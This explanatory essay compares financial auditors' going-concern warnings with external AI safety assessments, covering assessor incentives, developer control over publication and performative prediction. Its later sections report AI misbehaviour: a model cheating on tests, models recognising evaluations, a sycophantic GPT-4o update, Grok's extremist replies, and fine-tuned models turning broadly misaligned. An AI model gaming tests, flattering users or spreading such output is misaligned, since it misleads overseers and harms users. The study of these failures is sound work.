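In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for investors to sue companies and their auditors over misleading accounts. This lowered the expected cost to auditors of missing a failure, so the cost-ratio rule predicts fewer warnings. Geiger and Raghunandan found that the share of bankruptcies preceded by a warning fell from 59% to 45% after the reform.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, went out of business as a major firm the following year. Other auditors had seen that a disastrous audit could ruin them. The share of bankruptcies that auditors had warned about rose from 40% to 70%, but their caution then faded.

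These comparisons are fairly crude, because the companies that went bankrupt before and after each event may have differed. Smaller American audit firms also caught more failures after 2001 partly because they gave more false alarms. But a temporary change in what auditors feared is still a more natural explanation than a change in skill. It would be odd for auditors to become much more skilled within a year or two of a scandal and then lose that skill.

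### The Swedish sanctions

Sweden offers a closer test because auditors there face little risk of being sued. If they miss a failure, they mainly worry about the government board that disciplines them, which can reprimand an auditor, issue a formal warning or withdraw the auditor's license. The board issued one sanction connected with going-concern reporting from 2004 to 2008 and 37 from 2009 to 2013. Only two of the 37 were reprimands, the mildest kind.

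All the sanctions were for failing to warn. The board apparently never punished an auditor for an unnecessary going-concern opinion, so auditors faced worse consequences for missing a failure, while the consequences of a false alarm stayed about the same.

Swedish auditors responded by warning more clients, both those that later went bankrupt and those that survived. The evidence covers 7,143 private companies that went bankrupt and the same number of survivors, matched by industry, size and estimated risk. After adjustments for the companies' condition and the financial crisis, a company heading for bankruptcy was about 8 percentage points more likely to receive a warning from 2009 onward than before, and a surviving company was about 1.6 points more likely.

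The additional warnings were therefore about five times as common among the failing companies as among survivors that looked equally weak on paper. The auditors seem to have known, or at least suspected, more than they had been publishing. If they had added warnings at random to protect themselves, the rate would have risen equally in both groups.

Sanctions may not explain the whole increase. Sweden introduced its going-concern standard in 2004, and the share of bankrupt companies with a warning had already risen from 9.5% that year to 14.7% in 2006. Auditors may have been learning to use the standard. Sanctioned auditors also did not measurably change their reporting afterward, which is surprising if fear of another sanction was the main influence. The general threat of sanctions may still have affected the whole profession, including auditors whom the board never punished.

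A later change in the law fits the rule better. From November 2010, very small Swedish companies no longer needed an audit, so they could respond to a warning by dropping the audit. The threat of sanctions reduced missed failures less among these companies than among those that still needed one.

### Lack of skill

Many studies have tested whether auditors warn less when their clients pay more, as they should if they stay silent to protect their income, and have found no effect of fees. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees distressed American companies paid for non-audit services and the companies' chance of receiving a warning. One explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they fear losing the fees.

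Hope and Langli (2010) tested private companies in Norway, where auditors have much less to fear from lawsuits, and also found no link between unusually high fees and fewer warnings. This is stronger evidence against the theory that high fees discourage warnings, because high-paying clients should have the most influence where auditors face few other restraints.

However, fees are an imperfect measure of an auditor's temptation to be lenient. Troubled companies need more audit work, so high fees can be a sign of risk, which should lead to more warnings. Those extra warnings could hide some leniency. An auditor may also fear losing a client that pays only an ordinary fee.

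Auditors could miss many failures without holding back a warning. Some companies collapse because of events after the audit, and others hide the evidence. Going-concern opinions alone predicted American defaults no better than a model of financial ratios, as would be expected if auditors often could not tell which companies were in the greatest danger. The data on missed failures do not distinguish auditors who did not see the danger from those who saw it and chose not to report it.

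The Swedish figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. Under pressure, auditors issued extra warnings that were about as well targeted as the rest, so they had probably chosen to withhold some warnings earlier. But even in 2013, after five years of sanctions, 64% of the bankrupt companies had received no warning. Tougher penalties can make auditors disclose their doubts, but can't give them the knowledge to recognize which companies are at risk.

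### What AI assessors could lose

AI assessors also depend on the organizations they assess, though less often for fees. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of the work. Some of their co-authors work for assessors, so they know these arrangements firsthand but also have an interest in a larger market for audits.

According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to compensate all outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment contingent on the results. This rules out paying directly for a favorable result, but an ordinary auditor's fee doesn't depend on the opinion either, and the client still has influence because it decides whether to hire the auditor again.

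METR, a nonprofit that tests how much advanced AI systems can do on their own, is funded by donations. It says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations. But it accepts free use of models from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for research and engineering as well as for the evaluations. If METR quarreled with a developer, it could therefore lose free access to models it uses in its other work, as well as an evaluation assignment.

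Access to unreleased models is probably worth more to an assessor than payment. An assessor needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model before its release. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download.

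Developers choose whether to permit an assessment, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that permission. Government institutes face this pressure too. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money, so it does not need developers' fees, but it still needs their cooperation.

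Losing a client would matter less to an auditor that had many. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client threatens an auditor's independence once it provides about 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist assessor would struggle to stay below those limits.

The cost-ratio rule also needs changing to fit an AI assessor. A company that goes bankrupt stops paying its auditor whether or not the auditor warned, but a developer usually survives the failure of one of its systems and can still refuse the assessor access to the next. A correct warning may therefore harm the assessor as much as a false alarm. In that case, the assessor benefits from warning only if pB is greater than A, or p > A ÷ B. If losing access is at least as bad for the assessor as missing a danger, a purely self-interested assessor would never warn, even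 if certain that the system was unsafe.

Assessors have even less incentive to warn about unlikely catastrophes. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, warning is in the assessor's interest only if missing the disaster would hurt the assessor more than 1,000 times as much as losing access. A small nonprofit can lose at most everything it has. If losing access would take a tenth of that, warning isn't in its interest unless the chance of disaster is above 10%, however many people the disaster would harm.

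This calculation leaves out conscience and donors. Conscience may matter a good deal in organizations whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI. Donors who share that worry may forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed danger, so an assessor that relies on them could be inclined to warn too often. Nobody has measured how these incentives compare with the ones that favor silence.

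### Short notice

A developer can affect what an assessor finds without influencing the assessor's judgment. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors rarely have more than a few weeks to examine a system and often have only days. They may also face low usage limits, and some developers have updated a model partway through the tests, invalidating the earlier results. Assessors in this position may report no serious problem simply because they lacked the time to find one.

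The developer also knows far more than the assessor about how to get the best performance from its system. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks assessors of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, the software through which many customers use those models. It also gives them guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities. This should make dangerous abilities easier to find, since a model tested with poor tools can seem less capable than it is.

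Assessors who receive this help still rely on the developer's tools and advice, but they can reduce that reliance by also running their own tests. OpenAI has also given METR and Apollo Research, another specialist assessor, access to models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. These traces can show that a model has recognized a test when its final answers might not.

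### Who can block a report

A company cannot edit its auditor's opinion, although it can replace the auditor or delay publishing its accounts. An AI developer may have more control over what its assessors publish. OpenAI's published sample contract terms let assessors use their work for research and academic publication, but only after submitting it to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

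Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything an assessor discovers by using them. Some of the terms exempt results from models that are already public. The developer therefore has the most control over disclosure before release, when a warning would be most useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the system.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). Both sides understood informally that the review concerned confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had included the same notice about review and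 approval in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

The informal understanding is narrower than OpenAI's stated policy, which also covers factual accuracy. Correcting a wrong number is harmless. But if the two sides dispute whether a test shows that a model is dangerous, they may also disagree about which statements are facts, and the contract gives the developer the final decision.

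Confidential access can help readers too. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR published an account of how it did the review and promised an update if later changes to the public version affected its opinion. An assessor who has seen the full text can tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

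Readers can also learn about disagreements without an independent report. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI reported which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. Readers could judge those reasons, but they still relied on OpenAI's account of what the experts had proposed.

### Who pays for a missed danger

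Investors may sue an American financial auditor who misses an obvious danger, and the PCAOB may investigate. AI assessors have no comparable regulator, and Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the things AI auditing still needs. The contract terms that OpenAI published give the assessor detailed duties to protect OpenAI's secrets, but none makes the assessor liable to users or the public for overlooking a danger. These terms are only excerpts, and a court might find a duty elsewhere, but the penalty for disclosing too much is still far clearer to an assessor than the penalty for failing to warn.

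Liability would not necessarily improve the reports. The Swedish board penalized only missed warnings, and it got more false alarms as well as more correct warnings. If one missed danger could ruin an AI assessor, the assessor might refuse to approve any system, or add so many reservations to its reports that no one could base a decision on them. Small assessors might also leave the field, which would be a loss because a few organizations hold most of the expertise.

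### The missing evidence of bias

Assessors have published findings unfavorable to developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its June evaluation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any other public model it had examined in the same way. OpenAI could have blocked METR's report on that evaluation but approved it.

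These cases are evidence against the idea that assessors simply trade praise for access. METR criticized Anthropic's argument, and it described bad behavior by OpenAI's model while concluding that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that can improve itself. But neither finding required a developer to cancel a release, and an assessor who freely publishes moderate criticism might still hesitate over a warning that would cost the developer billions of dollars.

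No one has shown that AI assessors hesitate to issue warnings. The argument that they are biased relies on their contracts and incentives, and accounting research shows how unreliable such inferences can be. Auditors' fees create an obvious temptation but have no consistent effect on their opinions.

Researchers cannot yet run similar tests on AI assessors. They would need enough reports to compare assessors who depend heavily on a developer with those who do not, and a way to establish which systems were actually dangerous. METR's reports can't provide this comparison, because the three it produced without the developers' involvement all concerned downloadable models from other companies.

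The published reports also exclude any that a developer blocked. Researchers who study financial audits can count the failures that auditors missed because bankruptcies are public, and the audit reports that preceded them usually are too. If a developer blocked an AI assessor's warning and no accident followed, outsiders might never learn about it. To find out how often this happens, they would need a list of every assessment that began, including those that ended without a published report.

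## Whether a warning causes the failure it predicts

An auditor may also hold back a warning for fear of causing the failure. A company that could have survived might go bankrupt because its lenders and customers left after reading the going-concern opinion. The inducement effect is the part of the link between warnings and failures that is due to warnings causing failures. If this effect is large, some of the warnings that researchers count as correct did serious harm. Auditors who stay silent to protect a client are withholding useful information with little benefit to the client if the effect is small.

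### How a warning can do damage

Suppose a furniture maker has $3 million in cash and a $20 million bank loan that it must renew in June. In March its auditor publishes a going-concern opinion. The bank may refuse to renew the loan or demand a higher rate. Suppliers who used to wait 60 days for payment may insist on cash, and shops may order from a rival that seems more likely to deliver. Each response is sensible, but together they can use up the cash the company needed to survive until sales recovered.

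The evidence on loans is fairly direct. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) found that companies borrowing in the year after a going-concern opinion paid an average of 1.07 percentage points more interest than companies borrowing after a clean report. For the furniture maker, that would be $214,000 a year.

Some loan contracts restrict the borrower from receiving a going-concern opinion. Under such a clause, the auditor's warning can put a company in breach even if it has made every payment on time. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, found that lenders generally used the clause more often when the borrower's credit was weak or the loan was long. The borrowers most likely to have this clause are therefore among those least able to repay early.

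Higher interest does not prove that the warning did the damage, because the lender may be charging for a risk that was already there. Chen and colleagues also found that auditors' warnings gave lenders new information about borrowers' credit risk. But a company with a hidden problem may survive as long as nobody finds out. If an accurate warning reveals the problem and the bank then withdraws its funding, the warning has still caused the bankruptcy.

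### Four possible outcomes

A warning causes a bankruptcy only if the same company would have survived without it. Every company therefore has two possible results, one with a warning and one without, and these combine in four ways:

| | With a warning | Without a warning | How researchers count a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected survival | Survives | Survives | False alarm |
| Induced failure | Fails | Survives | Correct |
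| Prevented failure | Survives | Fails | False alarm |
| Unavoidable failure | Fails | Fails | Correct |

Researchers classify a warning as correct if the company then fails, even if the company was viable and the warning destroyed it. If the warning instead helps the company survive by prompting a rescue, they classify it as a mistake, although Hardies and colleagues point out that the auditor is clearly not to blame.

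A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people act on it, and self-defeating if it proves wrong because they do. Going-concern opinions could be self-fulfilling for some companies and self-defeating for others. After a warning, a retailer might lose its suppliers, while a manufacturer's board might agree to sell a factory that has lost money for years.

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a warning. Suppose auditors issue warnings about 1,000 companies and 100 of them go bankrupt, while only 20 go bankrupt among 1,000 companies with equally weak accounts but no warning. These figures fit two explanations. The auditors may have known from board minutes that the first group was in worse trouble, in which case all 100 might have failed anyway. If they knew nothing extra, about 20 of the 100 would have failed anyway and the warnings caused the other 80.

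Assigning warnings at random would show whether they cause failures, but no auditor could do that. Researchers could also look for something that makes a warning more likely without otherwise affecting a company's chance of failing, such as having a strict auditor. But companies choose their own auditors, so those with strict ones probably differ in other ways too.

### Comparisons of similar companies

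Most researchers have compared warned companies with unwarned companies that looked equally distressed. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* found that warnings significantly raised the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium. Hardies and colleagues cite a second Belgian study, by Gaeremynck and Willekens (2003), that also found evidence of the effect among private companies. They suggest that private companies may be more vulnerable than listed ones because they have fewer ways to raise money.

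In *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, Gleason, Nagle and colleagues (2022) found that American companies with warnings went bankrupt more often than unwarned companies with similar distress scores. The gap widened around the corporate scandals and new audit law of 2002, but not during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They interpreted the gap as a self-fulfilling effect, while Myers and colleagues interpreted the gap in their own matched comparison as a sign of what auditors knew.

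Matching companies on published figures cannot show which interpretation is right. The change in 2002 does not settle the question either, because auditors started to warn a larger share of the companies that were about to fail. That would have strengthened the link between warnings and bankruptcy even if warnings had become no more harmful.

Matched comparisons of British and Australian companies found no evidence that auditors' warnings cause companies to fail. These results deserve somewhat more weight than those that did find an effect, because auditors have inside knowledge, and the companies they warn about should therefore fail more often even if warnings are harmless. But they don't rule out an effect. Bankruptcies are rare, so a small sample could easily miss it, and the failures that warnings prevented may have offset the ones they caused.

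### How much auditors would have to know

Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (2023), accepted that nobody can measure auditors' private information. They instead calculated how large the inducement effect would be under different assumptions about it. Their data cover 20,773 company-years for publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2014:

| | Bankrupt within a year | Total | Share bankrupt |
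|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | 282 | 1,535 | 18.4% |
| Clean report | 240 | 19,238 | 1.2% |

The bankruptcy rate after a warning is about eleven times the 1.7% in Carson's count. Because the study used share prices and other market data, it probably excluded many of the very small companies that receive warnings year after year.

In the raw figures, companies with a warning were about 15 times as likely to go bankrupt as those without one. Papakostas and colleagues report a higher average risk ratio of 52.68. They used a statistical model to estimate each company's risk with and without a warning, divided the first by the second, and averaged the ratios. Very safe companies inflate this average. Apple's ratio in 2001 was 957 because its estimated risk without a warning was close to zero. The difference between the two risks, in percentage points, is a better guide to how much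 harm a warning might do.

Next, they gave each company a hidden score to represent what only its auditor knew. A high score makes both a warning and a bankruptcy more likely, and a score of zero means the auditor knows nothing important beyond the public data. If the scores vary widely, auditors' knowledge can explain most of the link between warnings and bankruptcies, leaving little for inducement to explain. The data can't show how much the scores vary, so Papakostas and colleagues tried several values.

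The second column below restates those values as bankruptcy risks. For a company with a 2% risk, it shows how high the risk would be if the auditor had bad private news of typical size (one standard deviation).

| Assumed spread of private information | 2% risk becomes | Average effect of a warning (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 9.97 | 7.08 to 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.12 | 2.74 to 5.60 |
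| 1.0 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.01 |

The effect fell to 0.28 points under the assumption that private information was mostly bad news and occasionally very bad. The highest estimate is about 35 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from an assumption that nobody can check.

The top row is hard to believe, because it implies that auditors learn almost nothing useful from their access to a company's records and managers. Choosing between the other rows is harder. An older statistical method estimates the amount of private information by assuming that all hidden influences follow a bell curve. For these data, it gives a correlation of 0.42 between the hidden influences on warnings and those on bankruptcy. Papakostas and colleagues convert this to a spread of about 0.49, close to the middle row, but another formula in their paper gives about 0.85, which would put the effect between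 0.7 and 4 points. They also doubt that the bell-curve assumption fits the data.

These estimates average over all the companies, including many that no auditor would consider warning, so they do not show how many of the 282 bankruptcies the warnings caused. The effect was larger for weak companies. With a spread of 0.5, a warning raised the risk for the video rental chain Blockbuster in 2009 from 2.9% to 10.7%. For companies whose debts exceeded their assets by at least 10%, it raised the average risk from 7.3% to 19.3%.

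Papakostas and colleagues were reassured that the effect was largest among companies with heavy debts and among those with an S&P credit rating, because a warning can directly harm both groups. Some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate after a warning, and S&P tends to lower the company's rating. But auditors may also know more about heavily indebted companies, such as how talks with the bank are going. The model assumes that private information varies equally for every kind of company, so it would count the effect of this extra knowledge as inducement.

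Papakostas and colleagues also assume that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, so they can treat the whole difference in risk as induced bankruptcies. Without that assumption, the difference would be induced bankruptcies minus prevented ones. If warnings bankrupted 3% of companies and saved 2%, the difference would be one percentage point.

The assumption also rules out negative estimates, so the fact that every interval in the table lies above zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The older method allows negative estimates and produced them for some companies. Papakostas and colleagues consider those results unreasonable, but warnings that prevented failures would also produce negative estimates.

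The study concludes that warnings cause at least some bankruptcies, since auditors would need an extreme amount of private information for it to account for the whole link between warnings and bankruptcy. It is reasonable to conclude that the effect exists, but the study provides much less evidence about its size and none about how many companies warnings save.

### Rescues that look like false alarms

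Japanese disclosure rules suggest how a warning might save a company. Since March 2003, managers of listed companies have had to disclose any substantial doubt about the company's survival, along with a plan for dealing with it, and auditors assess the plan. *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit* (Saruyama and Xu, 2019) compared companies that made this disclosure with others at critical points of distress, such as a second consecutive annual loss. The companies that disclosed cut their assets, debts and workforces more aggressively.

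These cuts may have prevented some bankruptcies, but the companies that disclosed still went bankrupt more often in the following year. Those that survived tended to stay unprofitable for a long time. Managers who admit serious doubt probably run companies in worse trouble, so the overall effect of the disclosure is unclear. Still, if managers act on warnings, it is risky to assume warnings never prevent a failure.

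Bosman argues from the Dutch record that fears of a self-fulfilling effect are probably exaggerated, because bankruptcy followed only about 8% of warnings within three years. The warnings therefore caused bankruptcy within that period in at most about 8% of cases.

But warnings can have large effects even when few warned companies fail. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 companies would fail without a warning. Auditors warn all 1,000, which saves 40 of the 80 but causes 38 others to fail. Now 78 companies fail, almost as many as before, but the warnings caused nearly half of those failures. The 40 rescued companies would count as false alarms, the problem Hardies and colleagues describe. Ruling out such effects would require comparing the warned companies with similar ones that received no warning, and Bosman acknowledges that the study has no control group.

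### Auditors who expect the effect

If auditors believe that a warning can cause a client to fail, that belief can change their reports whether or not it is true. In *Going-concern judgments*, Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003) had people play auditors and clients in an economic game. The auditor told the client what report to expect, and the client could then switch auditors to avoid a warning. When a warning could cause the client to fail, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched more often, especially if the evidence was a poor guide to survival.

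In another laboratory experiment, auditors who expected warnings to be self-fulfilling gave more weight to evidence that a company's problems were under control and less to evidence against its survival. These auditors may have sincerely concluded that the company was safe, in which case telling them to report their honest opinion would not have removed the bias.

An auditor who cared only about being right would be more willing to issue a warning because the warning itself can make failure more likely. If it raises a company's risk of failure from 5% to 15%, it is less likely to be a false alarm. Papakostas and colleagues reach this result in a simple model of the auditor's decision, although they note that a client's objections may stop the auditor from reasoning this way.

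If auditors do withhold warnings from the companies they consider most fragile, the companies that receive warnings are the ones better able to withstand them. Even a perfect measurement of the effect on those companies would then understate the harm that warnings could do to the fragile ones. And if a company fails after the auditor withheld a warning, researchers count it as a missed failure, just as they would if the auditor had noticed nothing.

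### How the effect changes direction for AI

An auditor's warning that a company may fail can help cause the failure by making it harder for the company to borrow, while a clean report can help the company survive by making borrowing easier. For AI systems, warnings and certificates may instead make the outcomes they predict less likely.

Suppose an assessor warns that users can trick a new system into writing software for cyberattacks. The developer fixes the weakness before release, and no attack follows. Anyone who compared the warning with later events would count it as a false alarm, and an assessor whose warnings all led to successful repairs would have a false alarm rate of 100%. Prevented failures may be more common with AI than with bankruptcy, because a developer can often add a safeguard faster than a struggling company can find new customers.

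Testing the original version of an AI system in isolation can help distinguish a prevented failure from a needless warning. If the predicted attack works on the old version but not on the new one, the warning was justified. Financial auditors have no equivalent test, because nobody can rerun a company's year without the auditor's report. But the test would show only that the weakness was real, not that anyone would have exploited it. A warning about AI can also cause the failure it predicts if attackers learn from it where to look.

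A favorable certificate could increase harm by encouraging people to use a system more and check it less. Suppose an AI system drafts prescriptions and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000. An assessor certifies this error rate, and it never changes. Hospitals then use the system three times as much, and pharmacists who trust the certificate become less careful:

| | Before the certificate | After the certificate |
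|---|---|---|
| Drafts per year | 10 million | 30 million |
| Dangerous mistakes | 100 | 300 |
| Share that pharmacists catch | 90% | 80% |
| Mistakes that reach patients | 10 | 60 |

The certificate is still true, but six times as many patients receive a dangerous prescription from the system. Greater use triples the number, and less checking doubles it again.

Whether patients are worse off overall depends on what the system replaced. If doctors used to write the other 20 million prescriptions themselves, and one in 200,000 of those reached a patient with a dangerous mistake in it, there were 100 such cases a year. The total would then have fallen from 110 to 60. If nobody would otherwise have written those prescriptions, no drop in doctors' mistakes offsets the extra harm.

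### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative prediction* is the modern name for the study of forecasts that affect what they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any published economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. According to the review *Performative Prediction* (2023), three other scholars replied that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction equal to the outcome it causes, as long as small changes in the prediction never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

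Let *c* be the chance of a serious accident that an assessor publishes for an AI system, and let *h(c)* be the actual chance once people have reacted. The forecast comes true if:

h(c) = c

Suppose that a lower published figure attracts more users, so that for figures between 0% and 12%:

h(c) = 12% − c

If the assessor publishes a 2% chance of failure, so many people use the system that the actual chance is 10%. If the assessor publishes 10%, most people stay away and the actual chance is only 2%. Only a forecast of 6% would match the actual chance. An assessor who kept replacing the published figure with the latest actual one would alternate between 2% and 10% forever.

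A yes-or-no warning has no such middle value. Whether or not the auditor warns, the report will look mistaken if the company would survive with a warning but fail without one, and correct if a warning would cause a failure that would not otherwise happen.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model the developer uses. If θ stands for the model and D(θ) for the outcomes that follow once people act on its predictions, then the performative risk is:

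PR(θ) = the average error of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ)

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention. Papakostas and colleagues treat a going-concern opinion the same way, comparing a company's risk with and without one.

The forecast with the lowest performative risk can be false. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the published chance and the result, counting an accident as 1 and no accident as 0. In the example above, publishing 6% gives an average penalty of 0.056. Publishing 12% frightens everyone away, so no accident happens and the penalty is only 0.014. The false figure scores better because it makes the outcome certain. Paying AI assessors according to this score could therefore encourage them to exaggerate risks.

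Accuracy is also a poor goal when more than one forecast would come true. Suppose lenders would stay with a company if its published risk of failure were 5% and leave if it were 60%, and either figure would then prove correct. Publishing 60% would do far more damage, though it would be just as accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible however people react, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

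People sometimes forecast an outcome in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's disease early enough to stop it from developing. Warnings about AI systems usually have the same purpose, so it would be a mistake to judge them mainly by how often the predicted accident happens.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how AI safety certificates affect behavior, such as whether customers use a certified system more or check its work less. The figures in the examples above are invented. Researchers could study the effect of certificates more easily than the effect of auditors' warnings. A developer could show a certificate to a random half of its business customers, then compare how much each half used the system and how often they caught planted mistakes. The experiment would measure changes in use and care, but it would be far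 too small to show any effect on rare catastrophes.

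## How an AI system's risk changes after it has been assessed

An AI system may become more or less dangerous after an assessment because people react to the certificate, the developer updates the system, customers train it further, programmers build tools around it, or users trust it with more tasks. A certificate can also prove wrong when nothing has changed, if the assessor misjudged the system.

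### Changed risk and changed knowledge

An engineer who rates a bridge for 40-ton trucks may later have to lower the rating to 30 tons, either because the bridge has rusted or because a better survey shows that it could never carry more than 30. Rust changes the risk itself, while the new survey changes only what the engineer knows about it. Better tests would have prevented the surveying mistake, but no test could have measured rust that had not yet formed.

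Accounting rules make the same distinction for events between the end of a company's financial year and the publication of its accounts. If a customer goes bankrupt in January, its unpaid December invoice was probably already worthless at year-end, so the company corrects the December figures. If a warehouse burns down in January, the company leaves the December figures unchanged and describes the fire in a note.

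An estimate of an AI model's capability can change while the model stays the same, as happened with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models with a new set of tasks, and the estimates changed somewhat. A later correction to the statistical method, which METR (2026) discussed in March, lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

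In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the risk has grown or the assessor underestimated it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models hack when they can use more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of task that one model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about four hours. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an average run with the larger budget cost about $10. Attackers could already afford that, so an assessor who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated an existing risk. If the run had cost $10,000 and the price had later fallen to $10, the risk itself would have grown.

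The risk also depends on what attackers know, but not on what the assessor knows. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards may work from the day of release, but it harms nobody until an attacker finds it. An attack becomes more likely if an attacker posts the trick online, but not if an assessor privately discovers this existing weakness.

### Updates by the developer

A developer can change an AI system considerably without giving it a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

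OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. An assessor who approved the changes one by one could therefore have missed the problem.

OpenAI also missed the problem in its own tests. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. That night they edited the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

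An assessor could have identified sycophancy as a hazard in advance, since OpenAI had been discussing it for some time, but could hardly have predicted when it would appear or how bad it would be. The updates were much easier to foresee. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a one-year certificate would have covered several different versions. OpenAI controlled all of these updates, but it did not announce the April one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An assessor who relied on announcements would therefore not have known to test the model again.

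OpenAI detected the change within days because so many users could see it. An update that made the model slightly more useful to a few criminals would not have caused such an outcry.

In July 2025 a change outside the model caused a worse failure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that a software update on the night of July 7 had put discarded instructions back into use. These included instructions to reply like a human, keep the conversation engaging, and reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI found that they led Grok to echo extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

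xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is right, an assessor who retested only the model would have found nothing new.

Nobody outside xAI could have predicted which old instructions would return, but there had been a warning in May. Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company then published the prompt, but this did not prevent the July failure. After May, an assessor had good reason to ask who could change Grok's instructions and whether anyone tested the changes before release. Brundage and colleagues classify governance and safety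 culture as slower to change than a system's behavior, so a finding that xAI controlled these changes poorly might have stayed valid longer than any test of Grok's answers.

The July failure was easy to detect because Grok replies in public. The same fault in an internal company chatbot might have lasted much longer.

### Further training by customers

Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit their own work. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that this can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave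 humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the share of such misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20%. With the newer GPT-4.1, it reached about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in a similar way when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Few customers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical and financial advice, which a careless customer might have in its records.

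The danger varies between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They note that GPT-4o's 20% came from questions picked to display interesting behavior, and that a broader set chosen in advance gave 6%. The effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill.

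In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination. On a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result, the averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size.

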